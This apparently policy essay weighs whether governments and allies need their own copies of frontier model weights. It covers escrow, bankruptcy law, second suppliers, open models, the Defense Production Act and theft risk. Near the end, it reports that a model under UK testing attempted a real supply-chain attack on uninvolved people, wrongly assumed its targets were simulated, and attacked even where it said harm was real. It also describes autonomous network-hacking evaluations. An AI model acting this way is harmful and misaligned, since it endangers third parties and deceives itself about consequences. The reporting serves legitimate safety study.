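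The exemption would be less reliable as a permanent arrangement, because Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and an agency could lose its exemption as suddenly as it lost the model. A standing rule would be better. It could require the Commerce Department to consult the intelligence agencies before restricting a model, and automatically exempt both the agencies and the staff who run the service for them. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* calls export controls a "blunt tool" and finds that the June letter did little to settle the deeper questions about using them this way. In an August letter released by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), senators asked the administration to explain its standards for limiting access to advanced models.

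An exemption also doesn't guarantee computing capacity. Anthropic had suffered outages and sometimes rationed Claude at peak hours because chips were scarce. An agency can reserve capacity on a remote service by contract, as other large customers do, but it can't prevent every outage. The NSA could probably tolerate a short interruption, or use another model, when looking for flaws in its own software. An interruption during an operation against a foreign network could do more harm, but such an operation shouldn't depend on an ordinary remote service.

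### What prompts and usage logs would reveal

Intelligence agencies often need a local copy of the model to keep their work secret, even when remote access is reliable. Suppose the NSA uses an AI agent to break into a foreign ministry's mail server. The agent must be given the server's address, the software it runs and the flaw the NSA plans to exploit. It then sends the model the result of every command, perhaps including stolen messages. After a few hundred exchanges, the machines running the model have processed a nearly complete record of the operation.

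Usage logs can reveal an operation even if they don't include the text of the requests. A log may record which account used the model, when, and how much text it sent. If a unit that normally makes 2,000 requests a day makes 40,000, someone who sees only the totals could guess that an operation is under way. A foreign spy could compare the times of those requests with the times of intrusions on their own country's networks and work out which intrusions were the NSA's.

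Developers have good reasons to keep more than the totals. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could investigate jailbreaks. It is not public whether the NSA's use of Mythos fell under a similar rule. If it did, an intruder at Anthropic could read a month of the agency's work on the first day. Foreign intelligence services would be the intruders most interested in the NSA's prompts, and Anthropic's current safeguards do not protect against their most sophisticated attacks.

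Monitoring for misuse creates another conflict, because Anthropic's filters flag attempts to hack into computer systems, which is part of the NSA's job. Anthropic's staff may have to read the NSA requests that are flagged. If Anthropic switches off the filters for the NSA's account, it may not notice when a thief uses the agency's credentials. On a classified network, cleared staff could do the monitoring. Claude Gov's risk scores already allow this without showing anything to Anthropic.

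The NSA therefore has a strong case for a copy inside a classified network when its prompts contain secret targets or methods, but a weak one for replacing remote access everywhere. Searching public software for flaws may require no secrets until the model finds a flaw the agency wants to keep secret. Amazon could hold the classified copy because the agencies already trust its cleared staff with secret data. As with Claude Gov, this would probably not add another organization that holds the weights.

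For a few operations, the NSA may not want even Amazon's cleared staff to see the prompts or logs. It could then put a run-only copy on its own machines. This would add one more holder of the weights, but the NSA still wouldn't need to be able to copy or alter them. The NSA might also want to retrain Mythos on its secret hacking methods, but Anthropic's engineers already work inside the agency and could help if they had the right clearances. Their presence also suggests that the NSA needs skills that the weights alone would not provide.

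The theft of a copy of Mythos with few safeguards would be particularly dangerous. In 2017 attackers used a stolen NSA hacking tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals and computers in about 150 countries. That tool exploited flaws only in Microsoft's software, and Microsoft had already issued a patch. A stolen copy of Mythos could keep finding new flaws in many companies' products, so no single patch would stop it.

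Keeping the logs from the developer makes the NSA's promises harder to check. The agency's contract was to bar the use of the model on Americans' data, but Anthropic can't enforce that term on a network it can't see. The NSA's inspector general and the congressional intelligence committees have the clearances to enforce it. They would need complete logs that the agency's operators can't edit or delete. An outside host such as Amazon could keep those logs more credibly than the NSA could on its own machines.

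## If a developer fails: escrow, second suppliers, open models and legal compulsion

The NSA lost access to Mythos 5 only briefly because the government had caused the loss and could reverse it. An agency could lose a model for much longer if the developer went bankrupt, got a new owner or stopped offering it. One protection is a standing copy of the weights, which the government keeps in case the service ends. The copy helps most in the first days and weeks, but an agency that prepares can cover most of that gap without one. After a year, the copy is probably worse than the models other developers sell.

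### Five ways to lose a model

| How access ends | Usual warning | What the agency needs on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Outage or cyberattack | None | Another working model, on machines the attack hasn't reached |
| Refusal | Often weeks or months of argument, then a deadline | Permission and the means to keep running the current version |
| Withdrawal of a model | Weeks or months | A successor it has already tested |
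| Insolvency | Months of visible trouble, then possibly days | Someone to pay for the machines and staff |
| Sale to an unacceptable owner | Months | The power to block the sale, or time to leave |

Outages are common and usually short, but one caused by a cyberattack could last longer, especially if the attacker destroyed the developer's files or altered them so that nobody trusted them.

Refusals are rarely a surprise. For example, the Pentagon and Anthropic had argued for months before the deadline in February 2026. Withdrawals are more routine, because developers retire old models to free chips for new ones. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model.

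Under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, a bankrupt company normally keeps operating while it reorganises, and customers may notice little. Under Chapter 7, a trustee sells the company's assets, and the service could end within days because running a frontier model costs so much. The quickest remedy might be for the government to pay the cloud company and a few key engineers to keep the model running until a buyer appears.

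The government has the most control when the buyer is foreign. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can take up to 45 days to review a deal and usually another 45 to investigate it, and the president then has 15 days to decide whether to block it. An American buyer is harder to stop. *Continuity by Contract*, published by GovLoop, a website for public servants, warns that even an ordinary acquisition can bring sudden price rises, reduced availability or an end to support.

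### What contracts and bankruptcy law can secure

An agency's cheapest protection is a contract that lets it keep using the model for a fixed time, whatever happens to its relationship with the developer. Federal service contracts can already include a standard clause that keeps a contractor working for up to 90 days after the contract expires, while a successor takes over. Ninety days may be too short for a model that many programs depend on.

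Ordinary contracts also deal badly with government orders that require a supplier to suspend service. According to Terms.Law, a lawyer's website, most technology contracts cover the supplier's own negligence and acts of God, and an order aimed at the supplier is neither. The supplier can argue that a legally required suspension is not an outage, while the customer can argue that the list of excusable disasters doesn't include regulatory action. A service-continuity clause would settle this in advance, though it couldn't authorise the supplier to disobey the order.

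A bankrupt company may "reject" a contract that both sides still have to perform, which leaves the customer with a claim for money it may never collect. In 1985 a federal appeals court let a bankrupt company take back a technology licence this way. Congress responded in 1988 with section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code.

Under section 365(n), a customer with a licence to intellectual property can keep its rights for the rest of the contract, as they stood when the bankruptcy began, if it goes on paying royalties in full. If the licence or a related escrow agreement entitles the customer to a copy, the bankrupt company must supply it on request and may not stop an escrow agent from doing so. The protection covers trade secrets as well as copyrights and patents. That matters for weights because a computer calculates them, so it is unclear whether copyright protects them.

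Section 365(n) doesn't oblige the company to keep its servers running, repair faults or deliver a new version. It also protects only licensees, and an agency that sends questions to a remote service may have bought answers but no right to the weights. To benefit, the agency would need from the start a licence to run the weights, with delivery postponed until the service fails. It would also have to watch for a sale of the company's assets, since a buyer may ask the court to transfer the weights free of existing licences.

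### Escrow: a copy that nobody can use yet

Escrow is a practical way to postpone delivery. The developer deposits the model with an independent agent, who releases it to the agency only under agreed conditions.

Governments have used software escrow for decades. A 2005 North Carolina law requires makers of voting machines to deposit their source code, the scripts that turn it into a working program, and full documentation. Diebold, a leading maker, objected that its machines contained other companies' software, which it could not hand over. It failed to win an exemption in court and withdrew from the state that December. A frontier developer could raise the same objection, because its models run on software that belongs to chipmakers and cloud companies.

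GovLoop recommends that agencies add model escrow to AI contracts "where feasible" and start with a trial deposit. Commercial escrow agents already offer this service, but no frontier developer or US agency appears to have announced a deposit of a frontier model's weights, so escrow is untested at that scale.

The agency needs the escrow deposit to include the model's weights and architecture, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), the inference software, the developer's standing instructions to the model, any safety filters, and any version the developer fine-tuned for the agency. Codekeeper, an escrow company, also includes training data and prompt libraries. The agency doesn't need training data to run the model, and leaving it out would make a developer more willing to sign.

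The deposit must also work on chips the agency can get. Anthropic trains its models on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026). Inference software written for one kind of chip may run badly or not at all on another, so a developer that uses several kinds should deposit a version written for the agency's chips.

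An escrow agent can verify a deposit by comparing the file's hash with that of the model in service. A match shows that the file is the right one, but not that it will run. The escrow company Codekeeper copies its clients' AI systems into storage every day, checks the copies monthly and offers test rebuilds. Rebuilding a frontier model would give the agent a usable copy for the length of the test. The agent could avoid holding a copy by supervising the rebuild on the machines of a cloud company that already has the weights.

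Some conditions for releasing escrowed weights are easy to check, such as a liquidation filing or a 72-hour service outage. A developer's refusal to allow a use is much harder to write into the agreement, because a developer that forbids a use is unlikely to agree to release its weights whenever it enforces the ban. It might accept release for uses it had already permitted, which would protect the agency's daily work but leave the ban in place. Software-escrow agreements commonly give the depositor, here the developer, about ten working days to object, and a contested release goes to arbitration.

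If the escrow agent stores the weights encrypted and never has the key, it doesn't hold a usable copy. The developer could split the key into three parts, any two of which open the file, and give one to the agency and another to an outside firm while keeping the third. The agency couldn't open the file alone, and a bankrupt or hostile developer couldn't stop the other two from opening it. Suppose a thief has a 2% chance each year of stealing the encrypted file, and the same independent chance of stealing each part of the key. The chance of getting the file and at least two parts is about one in 42,000, compared with one in 50 for an unencrypted copy at a similar site. The risk would be higher if the same intruder could break into several of these organisations, but escrow still adds far less risk than a standing, ready-to-run copy.

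Escrow is too slow to keep a service running. Codekeeper, an escrow provider, sells protection for the live system separately from the deposit a customer would use to recover.

### Second suppliers and the time it takes to switch

Until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, recalled warning Hegseth that the department was "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It said one of its aims was to avoid depending on any one AI vendor.

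The eight agreements provide fewer than eight replacements for Claude, since Amazon and Oracle matter here mainly as hosts. Nvidia's agreement includes its open Nemotron models, according to BeInCrypto's *US Department of War Signs AI Agreements With 7 Top Tech Companies*. Two models on the same host would also both fail if the host did. The agreements' terms are mostly secret. In July, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about contractual guardrails against misuse. Outsiders also can't tell whether the suppliers have promised to keep a model running during a dispute.

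Installing a new model is quick, but adapting everything people have built around the old one takes longer. A source close to Palantir, which helped bring Claude onto secure military networks, told Scientific American that swapping models was simple. But Defense One's sources said operators had to reconfigure the data they fed into the model, work out again how to share data with intelligence agencies, and check that the replacement behaved as expected. Palantir's Maven system, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, had prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool. Air Force Times (2026) reported that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the system.

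Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Others put off switching because they hoped for a settlement, but that looked unlikely by September, when an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation (Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)).

Users also have to adjust to a new model. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies why people trust machines too much, told Scientific American that the risk of trusting it too much might rise at first. People who have learned to catch Claude's mistakes will keep looking for those, while the new model makes different ones.

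Defense One's sources initially expected the delay to last at least three months and possibly a year or more. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Air Force Times that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on 11 September that the migration was nearly finished, which would put its completion about seven months after the president's order, sooner than Saunders estimated.

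But the Pentagon could take seven months over the transition because Claude kept working. Lawfare noted that Anthropic was to continue its services during that time. Axios reported that in April the military was still using Claude in highly sensitive systems, on the old terms and without the latest updates. A standing government copy of the weights would provide something very close to this, but the Pentagon got it from a copy on a cloud company's machines. If Anthropic and its cloud host had both stopped service on the day of the order, the Pentagon would have been without Claude for those seven months.

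An agency can shorten that gap by certifying a second model before it needs one and sending it a share of the real work, perhaps 10%. Its staff then know the model's faults and already have prompts that suit it. This costs money every month, and the agency has to repeat part of the testing whenever either supplier updates its model.

### Open models

Published weights are the only substitute that no company can withdraw. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them. An agency can store a copy on a classified network and run it ten years later, whether or not the developer still exists. The copy adds no theft risk unless the agency trains the model on secrets.

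In late 2026 the best open models trail the best closed models by some months, and they come from Chinese developers. American agencies are unlikely to trust a Chinese model with classified work, because testing could miss hidden behaviour. The open models they would accept, such as Nvidia's Nemotron or OpenAI's gpt-oss, may be further behind.

That lag also limits the value of a frozen copy of a closed model. If the best acceptable open model trails the closed frontier by eight months, a new frontier model stays ahead of the acceptable open ones for about eight months after its release. If the developer stops serving it after five months, the agency's copy is better than the open alternatives for only about three more months, after which the agency could download a better open model for free. The lag varies by task, though, and an open model that matches the old one on general tests may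 still do worse at the agency's particular work.

An agency can keep an open model installed as a fallback for routine tasks and adapt its main prompts to that model in advance. A model several months behind the frontier is probably good enough for summarising reports, but it may not be for finding new flaws in a hostile network.

### The Defense Production Act

When a developer can supply a model but is unwilling to, the government may try to force it. The main statute is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which dates from the Korean War. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the president can order a company to fill government orders before anyone else's. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software and IT services. The president can also require a company to accept a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities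 on conditions the president thinks necessary. Those broader powers are largely untested, and presidents have barely used allocation since the Korean War.

Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic in February 2026 included a threat to use the Defense Production Act (DPA). A defence official told Defense One that Hegseth would "not hesitate to invoke" it. By the day of the deadline, the administration had apparently dropped the threat in favour of the supply-chain designation, so no court ruled on how far the act reaches.

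Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that the answer depends on whether the government is demanding an existing product or a new one. Claude without Anthropic's contractual limits could be either. The government would argue that the weights and capabilities are the same and only the terms differ. Anthropic would argue that it does not sell that service to anyone. Neither argument is conclusive, but Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad allocation language arguably favours the government.

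An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product, and federal rules by default let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply. Courts have also grown sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers under vague statutes, and an order to retrain could raise free-speech questions if training decisions count as editorial choices. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at the firm Jones Walker, wrote that the threat to make a company redesign its safeguards was probably the most expansive act of government AI regulation in US history.

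An order to hand over weights differs from both demands, but the same test applies. OpenAI has delivered weights to Los Alamos, and Anthropic delivers finished models to the Pentagon's contractors, so the government could argue that weights are an existing product. A developer that has only sold remote access would have a better defence. The Biden administration's use of the DPA in 2023 is a weak precedent because it required developers to report information about their weights, not to hand them over.

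According to the Congressional Research Service, the act also requires the president to find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that meeting the need any other way would significantly disrupt the civilian market. Those conditions suit steel or vaccines but fit model weights badly, because a copy for the government takes nothing away from other customers. They fit chips much better, and after a developer fails, the most useful step under the act may be an order that gives an agency priority access to computing capacity.

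The DPA's main powers may also lapse. They were due to expire on 30 September 2026, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's August text of a stopgap funding act moved the date to 11 December. The president signed the act in early September (GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). A House bill would extend the powers to 2031 but allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41–0, but by mid-August the Senate had no matching bill.

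Even a valid order takes time. A company normally has ten or fifteen working days to accept or reject a priority order, and it could ask a court to block a more controversial one. Because refusal is a crime, Rozenshtein expects a developer to comply under protest and immediately seek a restraining order. An order achieves little against a company that has run out of money, and it can't stop engineers from resigning.

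### A day, a month and a year after the service ends

Suppose 2,000 analysts each save an hour every working day by using a closed model, and one Monday the developer stops serving it. The table assumes that the agency has classified chips available for every option, which is often untrue.

| What the agency has | First day | A month later | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing copy, ready to run | Works within hours, with existing prompts and software | Works as before | A year out of date |
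| Weights in escrow | Nothing | Works, if nobody contests the release | A year out of date |
| Second supplier, already certified | Works for simple tasks | Works for most tasks | Current, if the supplier keeps delivering |
| Second supplier, not yet certified | Nothing on classified networks | Probably still in testing | Probably works |
| Open model, already installed | Works, less well | Works, with better prompts | Possibly better than the lost model |
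| Order under the DPA | Nothing | Compliance or a lawsuit | Depends on the courts and on the developer's survival |

An agency with a standing copy loses almost no time. If the certified second supplier needs two days to take on the extra work, and the analysts then lose a fifth of the benefit for 20 working days while they adapt, the agency loses 12,000 hours. If the developer has ten working days to object to an escrow release and installation takes another five, the agency loses 30,000 hours. An agency that starts from nothing and takes seven months to switch loses about 290,000 hours. Most of the gain therefore comes from having any tested fallback, and a standing copy adds comparatively little.

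Without updates, the copy's 12,000-hour advantage over the second supplier would not last. If the daily time that newer models save each analyst grows by three minutes each month, an agency that stays on its frozen copy will have lost the whole advantage after a little over three months. The agency would do better to use the copy only while it moves to another model. The break-even point would come later if the agency had built complicated software around the old model, as Palantir had with Maven.

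The standing copy is hardest to replace when even a day's interruption is dangerous, for example during an operation. Even then, a contractor-held copy is usually enough if the cloud company has agreed to keep it running for a fixed period, such as a year, should the developer go bankrupt or try to withdraw it. The agency needs that promise directly from the cloud company, because a promise from the developer alone wouldn't stop the cloud company from switching the model off.

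The cloud company might also fail, or side with the developer. The agency could prepare for this by storing an encrypted copy of the model on its own classified machines, under an escrow agreement that withholds part of the key until a failure triggers its release. Obtaining the rest of the key would be far quicker than carrying a new model across an air gap and getting it approved. However, the agency would have to reserve enough chips in advance to run the model and use them for something else until then.

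## Allied governments: testing and using models without a copy

Unlike an American agency, an allied government that loses access to a model cannot appeal to the US president or Congress, and most allies have no frontier developer at home. Britain has still tested many of the leading American models before release, and there is no public evidence that it held the weights of any of them. But decisions in Washington interrupted allied access twice in 2026, which gave governments a reason to want their own copies.

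### How Britain gets access

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of its science and technology department, has no legal power to make a company share a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that AISI relies on developers' goodwill, and that changing this would take legislation.

In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. That September the Financial Times reported that officials were pressing the companies for a closer look at how their models worked inside, and that the companies were wary. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not let Britain's AI Safety Institute test a model before release. Later that year Anthropic and OpenAI both let it test unreleased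 models.

The institute now tests models with some of their protections removed. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute tested it with its cyber classifiers (filters that block hacking) turned off, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). In July, the institute tested a version of Mythos 5 with no safety filters, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues also studied the reasoning the model wrote out while it worked.

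Testers can do all of this remotely if the developer supplies the right version. The institute's published evaluations don't describe how it accesses the models, so outsiders can't be certain it has never had a copy.

British security agencies have benefited from the same access. In April 2026 Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts had said they could use Mythos through the institute. The NSA's closest British counterpart is GCHQ, which intercepts foreign communications and runs the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). What the agencies did with Mythos is not public. They may have used it only to look for flaws in British systems, as most of Anthropic's other early partners did with their own systems.

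If the institute had held the weights, GCHQ could have asked a fellow government body for them, and Anthropic might never have known. With remote access, Anthropic could at least see how much the agencies were using the model and could cut them off.

### What the institute learned about Mythos

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* illustrates what a government can learn without the weights. The institute gave the model separate hacking exercises at several levels of difficulty. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

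A real attack requires many such steps in a row. The institute therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attacker needs 32 steps to get from first exploration to full control. The institute estimated that this would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview had ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens, and took over the whole network in three of them. No model had done this before. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

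The model failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. But it got stuck on the network's ordinary office computers, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial controls. It was also still improving when it reached the token limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might have got further. However, neither network had anyone defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

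In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It took over The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance, but the first success on Cooling Tower is more informative.

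Ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each come to at most a billion tokens, or about four gigabytes of text. That is a small fraction of the size of a frontier model's weights, so moving the text between a British test network and an American data centre is no obstacle.

The institute has since built a harder network, Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network with no deliberately planted way in, whose security design had been reviewed by experts. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped the last one, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026)). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.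 It adds that a setup error gave the model a head start and that again nobody was defending the network. The NCSC responded by urging organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026)).

The institute also had a serious accident in July 2026, when Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack during a test, targeting real people who were not involved. Such an attack plants harmful code in software that other people rely on. Järviniemi and colleagues later found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. In similar simulations, it often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

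The institute had given its test agents internet access to imitate a real attacker. After the incident, it paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened that access and began monitoring runs in real time. It resumed most testing around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Several developers had similar accidents in 2026, so the incident doesn't show that the institute was careless, but it suggests that a cyber-testing laboratory is a poor place to keep weights. With remote testing, the weights stay with the developer, so a model that escapes the practice network is still far from them. If the institute ran the model itself, the weights could be on a machine in the same building.

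### Two interruptions in 2026

The US order of 12 June made no exception for allies, and it led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the order could even stop Anthropic's staff in Britain and Canada from using the models. It is not public whether the Commerce Department's list of 26 June included any allied agency, but the British institute had access by July, when its accident happened.

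OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request but objected to making this the long-term practice, according to RANE (2026). By mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could have new models from both developers, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

Prime Minister Mark Carney responded to the June suspension by calling for Canada to diversify. Brookings, an American think tank, argues that the order strengthened many countries' ambitions for "AI sovereignty", meaning the ability to use AI without a foreign government's consent. Brookings says this damaged the administration's plan to spread American AI around the world.

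Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. ITPro reported on 9 September that this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. Two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

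The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models (Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026)). This makes some sense, because a model that finds software flaws is most dangerous before defenders have fixed those flaws. But British hospitals and ministries run much of the same software, and the delay left British defenders further behind.

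On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the decision. The Straits Times carried the report the next day in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). According to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied behind the scenes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, counting from the Politico report. The interruption lasted more than a month for Mythos 5.1.

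Allied governments can't look up which rule now applies to them. The August framework is unpublished, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders don't know whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The executive order behind the framework doesn't settle whether a foreign government can be one of the "trusted partners". In September, Washington restricted British testing and allowed it again within weeks without publishing anything, which suggests that the written text may matter less than the administration's current view.

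### What a copy would give an ally

An allied government has a stronger case for holding a copy of a model it uses than of one it only tests. Butcher reports that the British government plans to use frontier AI to protect its departments from cyberattacks. If that protection runs on a remote American service, officials in Washington could cut it off in an afternoon as a side effect of solving a different problem. Part of the NSA lost access this way in June, but the NSA could complain to its own government, while Britain would have to rely on diplomacy.

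Britain may also want to hide some of its work from the Americans. The two countries share a great deal of intelligence but not everything, so GCHQ might want to send its most secret prompts to a cleared British data centre, which a British contractor could run.

If a copy of Mythos 5 had reached British government machines before the order, it would probably have kept running in June, as one at the NSA would have. But the US government could have blocked the delivery, because sending weights abroad is an export, and it could also block every later version. An ally with a copy needs American permission a few times a year instead of every day, which would help in a dispute lasting 18 days but much less in one lasting a year.

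Holding the weights of Mythos 5 would not have helped the institute in September. It wanted to test Mythos 5.1, which it had never seen, and it would have learned little about that model from the weights of Mythos 5.

American export rules can also apply to a copy held abroad. If the institute had held Mythos 5 for testing, passing it to GCHQ during the suspension might have broken the June order's rule on "in-country transfers". The US government would struggle to enforce the rule against an allied intelligence agency, but it could refuse to license the next model.

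Britain accepts a similar dependence in its nuclear forces. It can fire its Trident missiles without American permission, but it draws them from a pool shared with the US Navy and sends them back to the US state of Georgia for maintenance. This arrangement has worked for decades, partly because the missiles stay useful that long. A frontier model falls behind within months, so an ally with a copy would soon need a newer one from its supplier.

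### Which alternatives survive an American order

| Arrangement | If Washington orders the developer to stop service | If Washington delays the next model | Holders added abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access with a US licence or treaty | Works only if Washington keeps its promise | Works only if the promise covers new models | None |
| Hosting on allied soil, under the developer's control | Stops | No help | None, if the host already has the weights |
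| Run-only copy on the ally's machines | Keeps running | No help | One |
| Domestic model | Keeps running | Unaffected | None for the American model |
| Open model | Keeps running | Unaffected | None for the American model |

A licence that automatically exempted named allied agencies, and required a month's notice before any change, would have protected them in June. It would also cost little and create no extra copies of the weights. But the government that grants a licence can usually withdraw it. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, which would have controlled where companies could store advanced model weights, placed almost no restrictions on a small group of close allies (Carnegie Endowment (2025)). The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025 and the following year issued an order that treated Britain the same as China.

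A treaty would be harder to abandon, because other countries would notice and could retaliate. But governments usually keep the right to suspend such commitments for national security, which was the reason given in June. A treaty would therefore help most against carelessness, such as one department forgetting that another country's agencies depend on a service. It would help less against a president who had decided to cut an ally off.

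Britain could also pass a law requiring developers to submit their models for testing, as the EU has done. That would deal with a reluctant company. But if the American government ordered a company not to comply, the law would only force the company to choose which government to disobey, and a company based in San Francisco would probably obey Washington.

Hosting a model in Britain would keep British data under British law and could give cleared staff control of the machines. But if Anthropic still operated the model, the American government could order it to stop the service, because an American company must obey its government wherever its computers are. A British cloud company that ran the model under its own contract would be better placed, as Amazon would have been in June, though the Commerce Department could write to the British company too. That company would also hold a usable copy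 of the model and depend on American chips.

The June order named only Anthropic's models, so an ally could have switched to OpenAI's. Switching to another American supplier would not have helped the British institute in September, because the White House made its request to both companies.

Only domestic and open models can free an ally from American decisions about models. Domestic models are scarce. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada develop their own models, though neither is at the frontier. A government that funded a national developer would still have to buy chips. American companies design most of these, and US export controls can restrict their sale. But the government would be less exposed to a sudden American order, because the chips already installed would keep working.

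Open models are available immediately, and nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy. The institute found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier (AISI). Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

Even so, a few months can matter a lot for the hardest tasks. GPT-5.6, which came out in June 2026, failed Zero Energy 12 times out of 12, while GPT-6 Astra, which came out about three months later, succeeded 11 times. A British defender who had to fall back on an open model might miss flaws that an attacker with a newer model could find. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are also Chinese, and British agencies would probably be as reluctant as American ones to trust them with secret work.

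The British institute also has some protection because American developers and agencies find it useful. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests, and its free testing software, Inspect, has users in the United States. They want it to do more work that doesn't depend on early access, such as research into ways of verifying AI agreements. That would make the institute less vulnerable to another interruption, but it wouldn't help a ministry whose cyber defences had stopped working.

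### How custody could spread

If dependence on Washington entitles Britain to a copy of the weights, it is hard to explain why Canada, Japan or Germany shouldn't have one. They depend on the same American companies, and most have less influence in Washington than Britain does. Each time one ally received a copy, the next ally to be refused would also have more reason to feel insulted.

The United States could share weights only with the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. These countries have exchanged secrets with it for decades under common rules for protecting them. That is a reason to trust them with weights, but it doesn't show how much they need a copy. France could reply that it guards the secrets of its own nuclear weapons well enough to be trusted too.

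A wider rule would give a copy to every country with a testing institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with bodies like Britain's, including France and Japan. If those ten include the United States, the rule would cover ten foreign countries, including Britain. The table applies the theft formula to a single model, with a 5% yearly risk of theft from its developer and a 1% risk at each foreign government site, all independent of one another.

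| Rule | Foreign holders | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|---|
| No copies abroad | 0 | 5.0% |
| Five Eyes members | 4 | 8.7% |
| Every country with a testing institute | 10 | 14.1% |

These figures assume one site per country, which is optimistic. In Britain, for example, the testers and GCHQ would each have a reason to want a copy, and the armed forces might too. With two sites in each of the ten countries, the risk rises to 22.3%. Supplying more models would also add copies. If the five developers that have agreements with CAISI each supplied one copy of one model to each of the ten countries, there would be 50 foreign copies to guard.

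The sites would not all be equally secure, and the weakest would add the most risk. If three of the ten had a 5% risk instead of 1%, the chance of a theft would rise from 14.1% to 24.1%. The United States could set a minimum standard and inspect the sites, but a country that failed the inspection would be as dependent as before and would have a new grievance. American inspectors also could not point to their own industry as an example. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the British institute, told The Guardian that the AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

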